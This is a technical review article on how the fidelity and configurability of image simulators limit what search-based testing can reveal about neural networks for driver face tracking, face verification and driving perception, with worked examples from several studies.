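# Fidelity and configurability of simulators used to test machine-learning systems

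## What a test simulator does, and what fidelity and configurability mean

A test simulator is a program that turns a tester's settings into test inputs with known correct answers. The inputs are usually pictures, and the system being tested is a neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled examples to extract information from a picture, such as the position of a driver's eyes and mouth. Developers of driver-monitoring systems and automated cars test these networks on simulated pictures as well as real ones, because a simulator can produce pictures of situations that nobody has photographed.

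What a tester can learn about a network from a simulator depends on the simulator's fidelity and configurability. Fidelity is how accurately the simulator reproduces the aspects of reality that matter for the test. Configurability is how many properties of the input the tester can set, how widely each can vary, and how independently each can be set. In practice, there is sometimes a trade-off between fidelity and configurability, although their definitions don't require one.

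### Why a fixed test set is not enough

A network is usually tested on a fixed set of photographs labelled by hand. In *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested a deep neural network (DNN) that marks 27 points on a driver's face for IEE, a supplier of in-car sensing systems. They argue that public photograph collections are rarely assembled systematically, so a good score on them gives limited confidence.

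In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) ran into this limit with a network that classifies head pose. They started from a public dataset of over 15,000 pictures of 20 people, but 18 people had sat too far from the camera to resemble a driver, which left 1,000 usable pictures of two people. They used one person's pictures for training, so they had only 500 real pictures, all of the other person, for testing. Testing on those pictures cannot reveal a weakness that depends on age, skin colour or the shape of the nose.

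Labelling adds to the cost because somebody has to place 27 points on every photograph. People also place the points inconsistently. In *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) trained a network at Microsoft to find 679 points on a face, which they consider impossible to label consistently by hand. Rare events are even harder to collect. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) says that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that their fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers.

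Photographs also make it hard to vary one condition at a time. Suppose a network fails on a photograph of a driver whose head is turned and whose face is half in shadow. To find out whether the angle or the shadow caused the failure, an engineer needs a picture of the same face at the same angle in even light, which a stored collection will hardly ever contain. With a simulator, the engineer can move the lamp and render the face again.

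### One face image, step by step

Baltrušaitis, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *A high fidelity synthetic face framework for computer vision*, describe a renderer in enough detail to follow a single picture through it. The starting point is a mesh, a net of 7,127 points in space joined into small four-sided patches, which has the shape of a template face. The program shifts the points according to

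*V* = *V*₀ + Σ αᵢ φᵢ + Σ βⱼ ψⱼ

where *V*₀ holds the positions of the points in the template, each φ is a fixed pattern of shifts that alters the identity of the face, and each ψ is a pattern that alters its expression. The numbers α and β set the amount of each pattern. The team computed 53 identity patterns from scans of 101 people and designed 51 expression patterns by hand. A skeleton with four joints (neck, jaw and both eyes) then turns the head, opens the mouth and directs the gaze, within limits that rule out a neck twisted by 180 degrees.

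The program then applies one of 171 skin textures taken from scans, adds fine relief for wrinkles and pores, and attaches hair made of individual strands. It wraps one of 324 panoramic photographs around the head to provide both the light and the background. Simpler simulators use a lamp whose coordinates the tester sets directly. A virtual camera faces the head, and the rendering software traces rays of light through the scene, with 256 samples per pixel, to produce an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

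The label comes from the same mesh. In the simulator that Ul Haq and colleagues used, an engineer marks once which node of a head model is, say, the corner of the left eye. For every new picture, the program computes where that node falls in the image. If the head has turned so far that the eye is hidden, the correct answer is that the point has no visible position. The tester can then run the network on the picture and compare its output with this ground truth. IEE treats an error above 5% of the height or width of the face, whichever is larger, as critical. Because no human has to look at the picture, an optimisation algorithm can repeatedly use the error to choose new settings that may increase it, which is called search-based testing.

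### Kinds of fidelity

Lambertenghi and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately a model represents selected properties of the thing it stands for. Fidelity depends on which properties are selected, since a simulated face can be accurate in one respect and wrong in another.

A simulator can be faithful in geometry but not in appearance. The face model of Wood and colleagues has no wrinkles that form with an expression, so a frowning face can have its eyebrows in the right place and still look wrong. This flaw may affect a network that recognises emotions more than one that locates eyebrows.

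Label accuracy is separate from visual realism. *REFA* (2026), a study of facial animation for virtual-reality headsets, used roughly 25 million synthetic frames built from 800 scanned people. The frames differed visibly from real footage, yet the study describes their labels as perfect. They are perfect only by the simulator's own convention. Human annotators draw the jawline along the visible outline of the face, whereas the renderer of Wood and colleagues projects a fixed line on the 3D jaw into the picture. Wood and colleagues trained a network on synthetic faces and scored it against human labels on the easier part of a standard benchmark. Its mean error, relative to the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, was 5.61 without correction for such differences and 3.09 with it, so nearly half of the apparent error came from differing conventions about where points belong.

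A set of pictures can also misrepresent the population even if each picture is acceptable. Baltrušaitis and colleagues drew hair colours from worldwide statistics, which brings the set closer to real people, but they chose shape, texture, hair and lighting independently. In the later version of the system, this produced unusual combinations such as feminine faces with beards. A failure on such a face may be genuine, but we can't tell from the simulated failure rate how often it would occur among real drivers.

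A tester ultimately cares whether the network responds to a simulated image as it would to a real one. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) formally define this property for the cameras of self-driving cars in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*. Their definition uses a description of a scene, such as "one car close ahead, another far away, rain", a simulated image *x* of that scene, and the set *R* of all real images that fit the description. It also uses the network *f*, a distance measure *D* and a small tolerance ε.

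- Input-value fidelity holds if *R* contains a real image *r* with nearly the same pixels: *D*(*x*, *r*) ≤ ε.
- Output-value fidelity holds if some *r* leads to nearly the same output: *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*r*)) ≤ ε.
- Latent-feature fidelity holds if some *r* produces nearly the same activity in chosen inner layers of the network.
- Safety-aware fidelity holds if the outputs for *x* and some *r* agree on everything that matters for safety. Missing the distant car in only one of the two images does no harm to it; missing the near car in only one of them does.

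A network can produce different outputs for two pictures with similar pixels. The guarantee that Cheng and colleagues prove applies only if the simulated picture is so close to a real one that the network's output cannot change by more than the tolerance between the two. That distance can be tiny, as shown by adversarial examples, which are pictures altered in ways people cannot see but that make a network fail. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain the engineers' saying that "photo-realistic is not real". Fidelity therefore depends on the network being tested, and a simulator good enough for one network may be inadequate for another.

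Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the four definitions are one-sided. Each checks for a real match to the simulated image, but not for a simulated match to every real image. A simulator could therefore satisfy all four and still be unable to produce the images on which the network fails.

### What makes a simulator configurable

The number of parameters, or settings the tester can change, is the easiest thing to report and probably the least informative. Ul Haq and colleagues varied four in their experiments: three angles of the head, each between −30 and +30 degrees, and the choice among ten ready-made head models. The angles can be changed independently, but switching head models changes skin colour, face shape, nose and mouth together. If the network fails on one head and succeeds on another, the tester cannot tell from the experiment alone which feature is responsible.

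A parameter's range depends on the data behind it as much as on its numerical limits. *Multiple View Neural Regression of a Facial Shape Model* (2026) presents a head model built from 48 faces and reports that this is too few to represent the full variability of human faces. Widening the parameter limits would not make up for people missing from the scans. Limits can also protect fidelity by excluding head angles that no neck allows, which would increase the nominal range without adding anything to the test.

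Parameters also differ in whether an engineer can interpret them. Fahmy and colleagues describe when a network fails with rules about simulator parameters, such as the head being turned sideways by more than about 50 degrees. An engineer can picture this and estimate how often drivers turn their heads that far. A rule about the seventeenth identity pattern of a learned face model would be just as exact but nearly useless for this purpose.

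Cheng and colleagues distinguish the attributes of a scene, such as rain or a car ahead, from the settings of the generator, such as the noise of the virtual camera. Changing an attribute produces a different test case, while adjusting a generator setting changes how the simulator draws the same case and can make the image more realistic.

### The reality gap, false alarms and missed failures

In their review of 235 studies of driving-system tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues use "reality gap" for any difference between something simulated and its real counterpart. For judging a test, it is more useful to define the gap narrowly, as the difference between a result in simulation and the corresponding result in the real world. This difference can make a test misleading in two ways. A false alarm is a failure that appears in simulation but not on the corresponding real input, so engineers spend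 time on a defect of the simulator. A missed failure occurs on real inputs but never in simulation, and Lambertenghi and colleagues call the result "false confidence". Missed failures are worse for a safety assessment because nothing in the test results reveals them.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, stress that the reality gap consists of many smaller gaps, in physics, sensors, motors and system design. They distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a system's average score in simulation and its average score in reality. A small performance gap doesn't guarantee that the simulator predicts which situations cause failures. If a network fails in ten of 100 situations in simulation and in a different ten in reality, the performance gap is zero, but all ten simulated failures are false alarms and the test has missed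 all ten real ones.

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 report more than one type of measurement (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes), and measuring several types does not by itself show which discrepancies between simulation and reality change a test's verdict. A driving test can in principle be repeated on a real road, but a rendered face usually belongs to no real person, so it has to be compared with real faces that match its description, at a similar angle and in similar light.

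### Three kinds of simulator, and why the two properties may compete

A 3D renderer computes pictures from a geometric model of the scene, as in the pipeline above. It offers exact labels and direct control, but the pictures look artificial unless people put a lot of work into the model.

Image translation passes each rendered picture through a learned model that makes it look more like a photograph. The content should stay the same, but Wood and colleagues point out that it tends to shift, so they consider the technique unsuitable for precise labels such as the coordinates of facial points.

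A learned image generator is trained on a large collection of existing images and produces new ones, but it has no 3D scene from which to read labels. Additional components can make its output match a chosen condition. For example, ControlNet and IP-Adapter make a generator follow facial landmarks or masks (*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, 2025).

With all three, realism involves trade-offs, sometimes with configurability. The clearest example is time. Wood and colleagues needed 48 hours on 150 graphics processors to render 100,000 faces, or more than four minutes of processor time per picture. That is tolerable for a training set produced once, but awkward for a search in which each result determines the next settings. IEE's engineers got their simulator down to about six seconds per picture by designing the heads in advance, but this meant they could not generate a new head for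 each test.

Modelling effort also creates a trade-off between fidelity and configurability. The hair library of Wood and colleagues contains 512 hairstyles, each made by a specialist artist, and every additional realistic option takes more of that work. The trade-off is most direct for skin. Baltrušaitis and colleagues used the scanned textures themselves, rather than a parametric model with continuous settings, because the scans hold more detail. This makes the face more convincing but limits the choice of skin to a fixed set.

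The definitions of fidelity and configurability don't require a trade-off between them. In one system, hair is made of separate strands, which look more realistic under changing light than hair painted onto the head, and three numbers control its colour. Cheng and colleagues found that adjusting an image generator's settings made errors on simulated pictures correspond better to errors on real ones, so they used configurability to raise fidelity. Of the two face simulators that Fahmy and colleagues used, the more realistic one also had more parameters (23 against 13), though it took 100 seconds per picture instead of 20 and supplied no facial landmarks.

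## How the adjustable parameters limit which failures can be found

A simulator can reveal a failure only if it can produce the conditions that cause it. For example, if a network misplaces the eyes of drivers who wear glasses, a simulator that has no glasses will not reveal the problem, however many images the tester renders. Ul Haq and colleagues relied on a simulator for their automated tests, but they also call it a potential "limiter" because the tests can only contain what it can generate.

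The two simulators that Fahmy and colleagues used can each expose failures that the other cannot. The simpler one, IEE-Faces, has 13 parameters: three for the camera's position, three for its direction, three for the lamp's position, three for head angles and one for the choice of ready-made head. The more realistic one, IEE-Humans, has 23. Nine set the lamp's position, direction and colour, three set the head angles, one sets the camera's height, and ten describe the person, including age, freckles and pupil size. A tester can use IEE-Humans, but not IEE-Faces, to find out whether large pupils confuse the network. Only IEE-Faces, despite having fewer parameters, can reveal a failure that depends on a camera mounted off to one side, because IEE-Humans can only raise or lower the camera. Neither simulator has a parameter for glasses or a hand in front of the face.

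A factor that the tester cannot adjust may still be present in every picture at a fixed value. For example, a lamp that never moves casts shadows that can make the network fail. The tester will see the failure but will tend to blame the parameters that did vary.

### What each extra parameter costs

Testing every combination of a simulator's settings becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. IEE-Faces has 13 parameters, so with only three values for each there are 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations. Rendering them at 20 seconds per picture would take about a year on one machine. IEE-Humans has 23 parameters, which give 3²³, or about 94 billion, combinations, and rendering them at 100 seconds per picture would take about 298,000 years. The ten additional parameters multiply the total time by 59,049, while the slower rendering multiplies it by only five.

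Random sampling avoids part of this problem, because its chance of hitting a failure depends only on the parameters that matter for that failure. If a failure requires two parameters to each lie in a particular tenth of their range, about one random picture in 100 will show it, whether the simulator has 13 parameters or 23. But if it requires this of five parameters, only about one in 100,000 will. Search-based testing uses the results so far to choose the next settings, to try to reach such rare combinations sooner.

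### How the search works

Ul Haq and colleagues tested a network trained on 18,120 pictures made with IEE's simulator. On 2,738 further simulated pictures, its average error was 1.8% of the size of the face, well below the 5% that IEE considers critical. An average like this can hide a single facial point that the network regularly gets wrong. The researchers therefore searched, for each of the 27 facial points, for a picture on which the error for that point was at least 5%. They used MOSA, an algorithm designed to search for many targets at once.

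1. The program picks 27 random combinations of settings, as many as there are points.
2. The simulator renders a picture for each combination and supplies the correct positions of the points.
3. The network marks the points on each picture, and the program calculates the error for every point.
4. The program stores the best failing picture for each point. A point that has one counts as covered.
5. The program creates new combinations by mixing the settings of earlier ones and changing some at random, then repeats steps 2 to 4 with them.
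6. From the old and new combinations it keeps those that come closest to a failure on a point not yet covered, and goes back to step 5.

The search ends when all 27 points are covered or time runs out. It uses only the network's outputs, so an engineer can test a purchased network whose supplier keeps the internals secret. The same search can be used with a learned image generator by varying the generator's internal numbers instead of named settings.

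Because chance affects the result, Ul Haq and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times for two hours. MOSA and three related algorithms produced severe errors on more than 93% of the points on average, and on all 27 in some runs, compared with 41% for random search. MOSA also did significantly better than FITEST, a variant that explores less because it keeps fewer combinations as it covers more points.

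These percentages count every point that the network misplaced badly on at least one picture, so they are not failure rates. Some of the errors are also unavoidable, for example when a dark shadow hides the point. The guided search was much better than random search at finding difficult pictures, but the comparison does not measure how often drivers would encounter them. The study also did not examine whether the failures carry over to real faces.

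The size of the errors gave the engineers some clues about their causes. Point 7 had one of the largest errors and was visible in only 79% of the training pictures, compared with 84% for the matching point on the other side of the face. The four mouth points also had large errors, although they were visible in more than 92% of the pictures. Mouths vary more in shape and size across the head models than other features do, so their points are harder to learn.

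### Tracing one failure to a shadow

The largest errors were at point 26, on the mouth. To find out when they occurred, Ul Haq and colleagues took 3,854 pictures from five of the searches and fitted a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the pictures by their settings so that the pictures in each final group have similar errors. The settings include the angles of the head, which are pitch (nodding), roll (tilting towards a shoulder) and yaw (turning to the side). For head model 9, the tree produced these rules, among others.

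| Pitch | Roll | Yaw | Average error for point 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 18.41° | any | any | 0.04 |
| at least 18.41° | below −22.31° | below 17.06° | 0.26 |
| at least 18.41° | below −22.31° | 17.06° to 19° | 0.71 |
| at least 18.41° | below −22.31° | at least 19° | 0.36 |

An error of 0.71 means the network placed the point almost three quarters of a face from its true position. This happened in a band of yaw less than two degrees wide. A grid with the values −30, 0 and 30 degrees would miss it. Uniform random sampling over the ten heads and three angles would land in it about once in 12,500 pictures, or once in 21 hours at six seconds per picture. Each rule in the tree required at least 40 pictures, so the searches must have produced at least that many there.

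The researchers then compared two pictures, one that fitted the first rule and had an error of 0.013, and one that fitted the third and had an error of 0.89. In the second picture, the head was turned further down and to the right, and a shadow fell across the face. They rendered that picture again with only the lamp moved, so that the shadow fell in a different direction, and concluded that the shadow was the root cause of the larger error.

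The tree could not have revealed this, because the search varied only the head model and the three angles. The tree's rules predict the error accurately for one position of the lamp. With the lamp elsewhere, the same head angles might be harmless and others might cause failures. The simulator could move the lamp, so the limit came from the choice of search parameters, not the software. Including the lamp's three coordinates would have let the search find such failures, but would have increased the number of parameters from four to seven.

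The ready-made heads involve a similar compromise. They kept rendering down to six seconds per picture, so a two-hour search could produce up to 1,200 pictures, compared with 72 at the 100 seconds per picture of IEE-Humans. But an engineer cannot separately vary the brown skin, broad face, aquiline nose and uneven mouth of head model 9. Separating just these four features, with two versions of each, would take 16 heads, and engineers have to mark the facial points on every head by hand.

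The search also exposed a defect in the simulator. While analysing the results, the engineers noticed that some positions labelled as correct were wrong, because the skin texture did not line up with the mesh nodes that define the facial points. A search for large errors tends to select mislabelled pictures, since a network that places the point correctly on one still appears to fail. Engineers therefore have to check the labels of the worst failures before attributing those failures to the network.

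### Known causes, unknown causes and informative failures

Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, searched up to 62 parameters and described mathematically what such a search can establish. They write ψ for everything that shapes a real picture, *x* for the picture, *y* for its correct answer, *f* for the network and *L* for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The average loss in the real world is

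E<sub>ψ∼a</sub> [ E<sub>(x,y)∼p(x,y|ψ)</sub> [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ] ]

where *a* describes how often each set of conditions occurs and *p* describes the pictures that arise under those conditions. They then divide ψ into ψₖ, the known factors, such as the angle of the camera, and ψᵤ, the factors that nobody has identified. When collecting photographs, a tester can hardly control the known factors and cannot even list the unknown ones.

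In a simulator, a list of settings ρ takes the place of ψ, and the tester knows every entry. The search looks for any ρ in the permitted set *C* for which

E<sub>(x,y)∼q(x,y|ρ)</sub> [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) ] > *T*

where *q* describes the simulator's pictures and *T* is the threshold above which the output counts as a failure. The set *C* determines the reach of the test. Developers cannot build a parameter for a cause they have not thought of, so the simulator either leaves the unknown factors out or fixes them at some value.

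A simulated failure is useful only if the network would also do badly on a corresponding real picture. To express this, Ruiz and colleagues assume a mapping τ from the simulator's settings to real conditions and require that

P [ |*L*(*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ) − *L*(*x*ᵣ, *y*ᵣ)| < ε ] > θ

Here *x*ₛ is a simulated picture with settings ρ, *x*ᵣ is a real picture taken under the conditions τ(ρ), ε is small and θ is close to 1. The network's loss must therefore be about the same on the two pictures nearly always, which Ruiz and colleagues call a moderately strong assumption. They also cite a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that the error on real data is less than the sum of the error on simulated data, the distance between the two distributions and the disagreement between the two ways of labelling. But the theorem concerns average error, while a tester wants to know about individual failures.

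Like the fidelity definitions of Cheng and colleagues, this condition guards against false alarms but not missed failures. A simulator that could render only one face, but accurately, would meet it. Fidelity makes the failures inside *C* believable, but finding other failures requires a larger *C*.

### Searching with a policy

A renderer generally provides no gradient, meaning that the tester cannot calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in a setting. Ruiz and colleagues therefore use a policy, a probability distribution from which the program draws settings. Theirs is a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a centre that the program learns. In each round the program draws *K* lists of settings, renders the pictures and measures the loss. It stops if any loss exceeds *T*. Otherwise it adjusts the numbers ω that define the policy using

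(1/*K*) Σ ∇<sub>ω</sub> log π<sub>ω</sub>(ρₖ) *A*ₖ, with *A*ₖ = *R*(ρₖ) − β

where π<sub>ω</sub> is the policy, *R* is the reward for a list of settings and β is a baseline. The adjustment moves the centre towards settings that earned more than the baseline and away from those that earned less. The paper defines the reward as the negative of the loss, which must be a slip, because the search can only move towards failures if the reward rises with the loss.

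The simulator combined FLAME, a head model built from 3,800 scans, with a model of skin textures. The networks under test performed face verification, deciding whether two pictures show the same person. They converted each picture into a list of numbers and accepted the pair as one person if the cosine similarity of the two lists exceeded a threshold.

### A weakness planted on purpose

Before looking for unknown failures, Ruiz and colleagues tested whether they could find a known one with the simulator. They described head angle on a scale where −1 and 1 are full profiles. They trained a normal network on about 491,000 real photographs and two weakened networks on subsets of them. One subset left out heads turned far to the negative side (about 440,000 photographs remained), and the other left out heads turned far to the positive side (about 449,000 remained). They then rendered 25 faces,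 each once from the front and once at a varying angle, and measured the similarity between the two views. The table gives the area between the normal network's similarity curve and that of each weakened network, so a larger number means a greater loss of performance.

| Photographs removed from training | Yaw −1 to −0.5 | Yaw −0.5 to 0.5 | Yaw 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side | 8.69 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
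| Positive side | 2.71 | 2.76 | 8.46 |

They also compared average similarity at three single angles.

| Difference in similarity | Yaw −1 | Yaw 0 | Yaw 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal minus negative-side network | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Normal minus positive-side network | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Negative-side minus positive-side network | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

Each weakened network did worst on the side missing from its training, so testing in the simulator revealed the planted weakness. But the network trained without negative-side photographs also lost 0.10 at the opposite profile, while the other network lost only 0.01 at the profile opposite its own missing side. The researchers attribute the general drop to the smaller training sets, but the two sets were nearly the same size, so this does not explain the difference. They also knew in advance which parameter to vary, and they inferred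 the weakness on real faces from the missing photographs instead of measuring it on real profiles.

### Searching through 30 and 62 parameters

Ruiz and colleagues then searched for unusual faces that would fool a network with 99.1% accuracy on a standard set of real photographs. They varied 15 shape parameters and 15 texture parameters, each within two standard deviations of the average, and had the network compare a frontal picture with a profile of the same simulated person. On 100 random faces, the network's accuracy was 99% and the average similarity was 0.518. Of 100 searches of up to 200 rounds each, 64 ended with a face that the network failed to match (an "accuracy" of 36%), and the average similarity was 0.263, below the threshold of 0.298.

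A harder version varied 30 shape parameters, 30 texture parameters, yaw up to 90 degrees either way and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. The four networks tested differed in their design or in the loss function used to train them (ArcFace or CosFace). The table gives accuracy, with average similarity in brackets.

| Testing method | ArcFace CBAM-ResNet50 | CosFace CBAM-ResNet50 | ArcFace SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | ArcFace MobileNet |
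|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 99.9% (0.766) | 99.9% (0.696) | 99.8% (0.738) | 100% (0.825) |
| Gaussian random | 99.3% (0.695) | 99.6% (0.637) | 97.7% (0.663) | 99.8% (0.751) |
| Random optimisation | 93% (0.414) | 86% (0.318) | 73% (0.348) | 96% (0.454) |
| Policy search | 49% (0.282) | 57% (0.281) | 34% (0.305) | 58% (0.372) |

Accuracy is measured differently across the rows. For the two kinds of random sampling, it is the share of 1,000 draws that the network got right. For the other two methods, it is the share of 100 whole searches that failed to find an error. The fairest comparison is between policy search and random optimisation, a simpler search that takes random steps. On the first network, policy search found an error in 51 of 100 runs and random optimisation in 7.

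Ruiz and colleagues also claim that their method needs far fewer samples than random sampling, because it found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations while uniform sampling found one in 1,000. That is about four times the rate, but a single failure is a weak basis for the comparison. Their table also shows that the same network was 99.3% accurate under Gaussian sampling, which spreads its draws more widely. That is about seven failures per 1,000 samples, compared with about four per 1,000 iterations for the policy search. The results support guiding the search rather than taking random steps, but they do not show that guided search needs fewer samples per failure than every kind of random sampling.

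### Regions of failure

A single failing face could be a fluke, so Ruiz and colleagues also looked for whole regions of failure. Their method lays a grid over the parameters around a known failure and tests the neighbouring points, two for each parameter. Whenever a neighbour also fails, the method adds it to the region and tests its neighbours in turn. With 62 parameters, each point has 124 neighbours, and the number of grid points in a region can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

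The demonstration of the method varied only two parameters, the first shape parameter and the first texture parameter. Only one of the four networks, ArcFace CBAM-ResNet50, had a region of failure. ArcFace MobileNet stayed far above the threshold everywhere and looked the most robust. Yet with 62 parameters, 42 of the 100 searches found a face that ArcFace MobileNet could not match. A tester who had seen only the two-parameter result would have considered the network safe. The pictures in the two experiments also differed in pose and expression, so the extra shape and texture parameters may not explain the whole change.

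### What this face model could and could not show

The faces that fooled the networks often had a long nose or tucked-in jaw, very pale or dark skin, or a marked difference between left and right. In their *Supplementary Material*, Ruiz and colleagues trace part of this to the third and fourth shape parameters. The fourth, for example, tucks in the jaw. This is hard to see from the front but obvious in profile, so front and profile pictures look less like the same person. They had to render the faces to discover what these parameters did.

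Ruiz and colleagues could connect only head angle to real data. Another network can estimate the angle of a real head, and an angle means the same thing in a simulator as in a photograph. Shape and texture involve so many dimensions that finding a real face close to a given simulated one would be almost impossible without an enormous collection. We therefore do not know how many of the failures on unusual faces are false alarms. Ruiz and colleagues also warn that a simulator that cannot produce enough variety may fail to detect a bias in the network. The test would then show no problem for the people whom the simulator represents worst.

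### Does testing get harder as parameters are added?

Adding parameters lets the search find more kinds of failure, but it can also make the search less likely to succeed. On the same network, the policy search succeeded in 64 of 100 runs with 30 parameters and in 51 of 100 with 62 parameters. The two tests were not equally difficult, since the 30-parameter test always used a profile, while the 62-parameter test had to find a suitable angle. But the researchers report that the search often got stuck at the limits of the parameter ranges, and that this problem was worse with more parameters.

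*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the sharpest contrast between random and guided testing, using one simulated driving situation and two mathematical functions that stand in for a test. The study scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it predicted the dangerous settings.

| Test | Parameters | Random sampling | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical function | 2 | 0.829 | 0.985 |
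| Car cutting in ahead | 3 | 0.855 | 0.947 |
| Mathematical function | 4 | 0.029 | 0.962 |

Random sampling performed very poorly with four parameters, even though Wu and colleagues allowed 30,000 samples for that test, compared with 900 for the two-parameter function. The dangerous region covered about 0.004% of the four-parameter space, so only about one in 30,000 random samples would land in it. The region's small size explains the poor result better than the number of parameters does, because random sampling would easily find a large dangerous region even with four parameters.

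In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures of a car's interior. Their renderer had 19 adjustable features, such as the driver's seat belt, the position of a phone and the direction of a child seat. Most features had only two values, but together they allow more than eight million combinations, even before counting the angle of the luggage. When one wrong answer counted as a failure, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 60.0% of the scenes from guided search and 38.2% of those from random sampling. When a failure required several wrong answers (a weighted score of 0.8 or lower), the figures were 15.2% and 1.5%, so guided search gave a much larger relative improvement for the rarer failures.

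Sorokin and Friedl also grouped similar failures to see how many different kinds each method found. In the question-answering test, guided search and random sampling both found failures in every group for three of the five systems and in more than 95% of the groups for the other two. When the systems had to describe the scene freely, guided search found failures in 86% of the groups for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for random sampling. With the same 19 features, the advantage of guided search depended heavily on the task and on what counted as a failure.

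The kind of parameter also matters. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which studies failures in networks that predict what will happen next in an environment, reports that ordinary search remains competitive when there are few parameters or they are all of the same kind. A search that treats each type of parameter differently helps most when the parameters have distinct meanings and affect one another. This is often true of face simulators, since lamp position, head angle and choice of head are different kinds of setting, and the shadow on point 26 depended on at least the lamp and the head angles together.

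None of these studies changes only the number of adjustable parameters. To measure the effect of that number, a researcher would have to keep the simulator, network and time budget the same, make a few more parameters adjustable at a time, and count the kinds of failure found and the images needed to find them.

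## How realism decides which failures are real, and how to measure it

A search can find hundreds of pictures on which a network fails, but an engineer still has to know which of those failures would happen with a real camera. That depends on fidelity, which testers measure in several ways that can give contradictory results for the same simulator.

### How unrealistic pictures mislead a test

A simulator can mislead by adding something that reality lacks. Suppose it draws a hard edge where the hair meets the forehead, and the network mistakes the edge for an eyebrow. The failure would not occur with a real driver, so it is a false alarm. A simulator can also leave things out, such as camera noise, motion blur, reflections or a scarf across the chin. These make real images harder to interpret, so a network may pass every simulated test and still fail in a car.

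The same flaw in a simulator can hide real failures or produce false ones. If simulated skin is too smooth, the corner of the mouth may be the only strong edge nearby, which makes it easy to find. The test then misses failures that occur on faces with stubble or blotchy skin. But a network trained on photographs may depend on skin texture to separate the face from the background, and could fail on the smooth face even though nobody has skin like that. An engineer cannot tell from the image alone which error will occur.

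The network's training matters too. IEE's facial-point network was trained on images from the same simulator that was later used to test it. The simulator's rendering quirks were present throughout training, so they probably caused few false alarms, but neither the training nor the test included real camera noise. Training on photographs would have included that noise but not the rendering quirks.

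A simulated picture can look real to a person and still change a network's output, because the network adds up many small errors. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, and a unit in the network may multiply each one by a weight and sum the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, and every number changes by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by about 3.1. Nobody would notice the change in the picture, but it could easily reverse the unit's response. Adversarial examples use changes chosen to have this effect. A renderer's errors would match the signs of a unit's weights only by chance, but many of these errors recur in every picture, so one that does match will distort the whole test.

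Some obvious flaws are harmless. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a generator that draws the wrong outline for a pedestrian 200 metres from a slow car.

### Four kinds of match between simulated and real pictures

Cheng and colleagues' four definitions of fidelity distinguish these cases. As before, *R* is the set of real pictures that fit the description of the simulated picture *x*, *f* is the network, *D* is a distance and ε is a tolerance. The activity in layer *l* of the network is *f*ₗ, and *S* reduces the network's output to the facts that matter for safety. The table gives a violation of each definition on a rainy road with one car close ahead and another far away.

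| Fidelity | Condition on some *r* in *R* | A mismatch that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Input value | *D*(*x*, *r*) ≤ ε | The simulated rain is much brighter than real rain |
| Output value | *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*r*)) ≤ ε | The network finds the far car only in the real picture |
| Latent feature | *D*(*f*ₗ(*x*), *f*ₗ(*r*)) ≤ ε for every chosen layer *l* | The network finds both cars in both pictures, but through different inner activity |
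| Safety-aware | *S*(*f*(*x*)) = *S*(*f*(*r*)) | The network misses the near car in only one picture |

To compute *S*, a program first rewrites the network's output in the form of the scene description. Suppose the network misses both cars in the real picture. The description becomes "near car 0, far car 0, rain 1", with rain keeping its original value because the network's output does not include weather. If the network misses only the far car in the simulated picture, the description is "near car 1, far car 0, rain 1". *S* keeps only the near car, so the result is 0 for the real picture and 1 for the simulated one. The two results do not match, which means the simulation has failed to show a dangerous error.

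All four definitions share a weakness, which is the word "some". A description such as "car ahead, rain" fits very many real pictures, including a few taken through a smeared lens. If the network misses the near car in just one of them, a simulated picture with the same miss counts as faithful, even though the network would find the car in nearly every real picture of that scene. Vaguer descriptions make the definitions easier to satisfy. Ruiz and colleagues set a stricter condition for useful failures in this respect, because they require the simulated and real losses to agree nearly always.

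In practice the comparison is stricter, because a tester has only a limited collection of real pictures. Cheng and colleagues point out that the closest match in the collection can't be closer than the closest match in all of *R*, so the measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance. With one photograph per scene, the measurement may well make a simulator look worse than it is under the formal definition.

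### Tuning a generator until its errors match

Cheng and colleagues also propose a way to raise fidelity without access to the generator's inner workings. They add a filter *C* with adjustable settings θ after the generator *G*. The aim is to choose the settings that minimise

Σ loss( *S*(*f*(*r*)), *S*(*f*(*C*<sub>θ</sub>(*G*(*sd*)))) )

where the sum runs over pairs of a real picture *r* and a simulated picture of the same scene description *sd*. The loss can be 1 for any disagreement and 0 otherwise, or it can add up the differences in each safety-relevant fact. Any optimisation method will do, and the network under test stays as it is.

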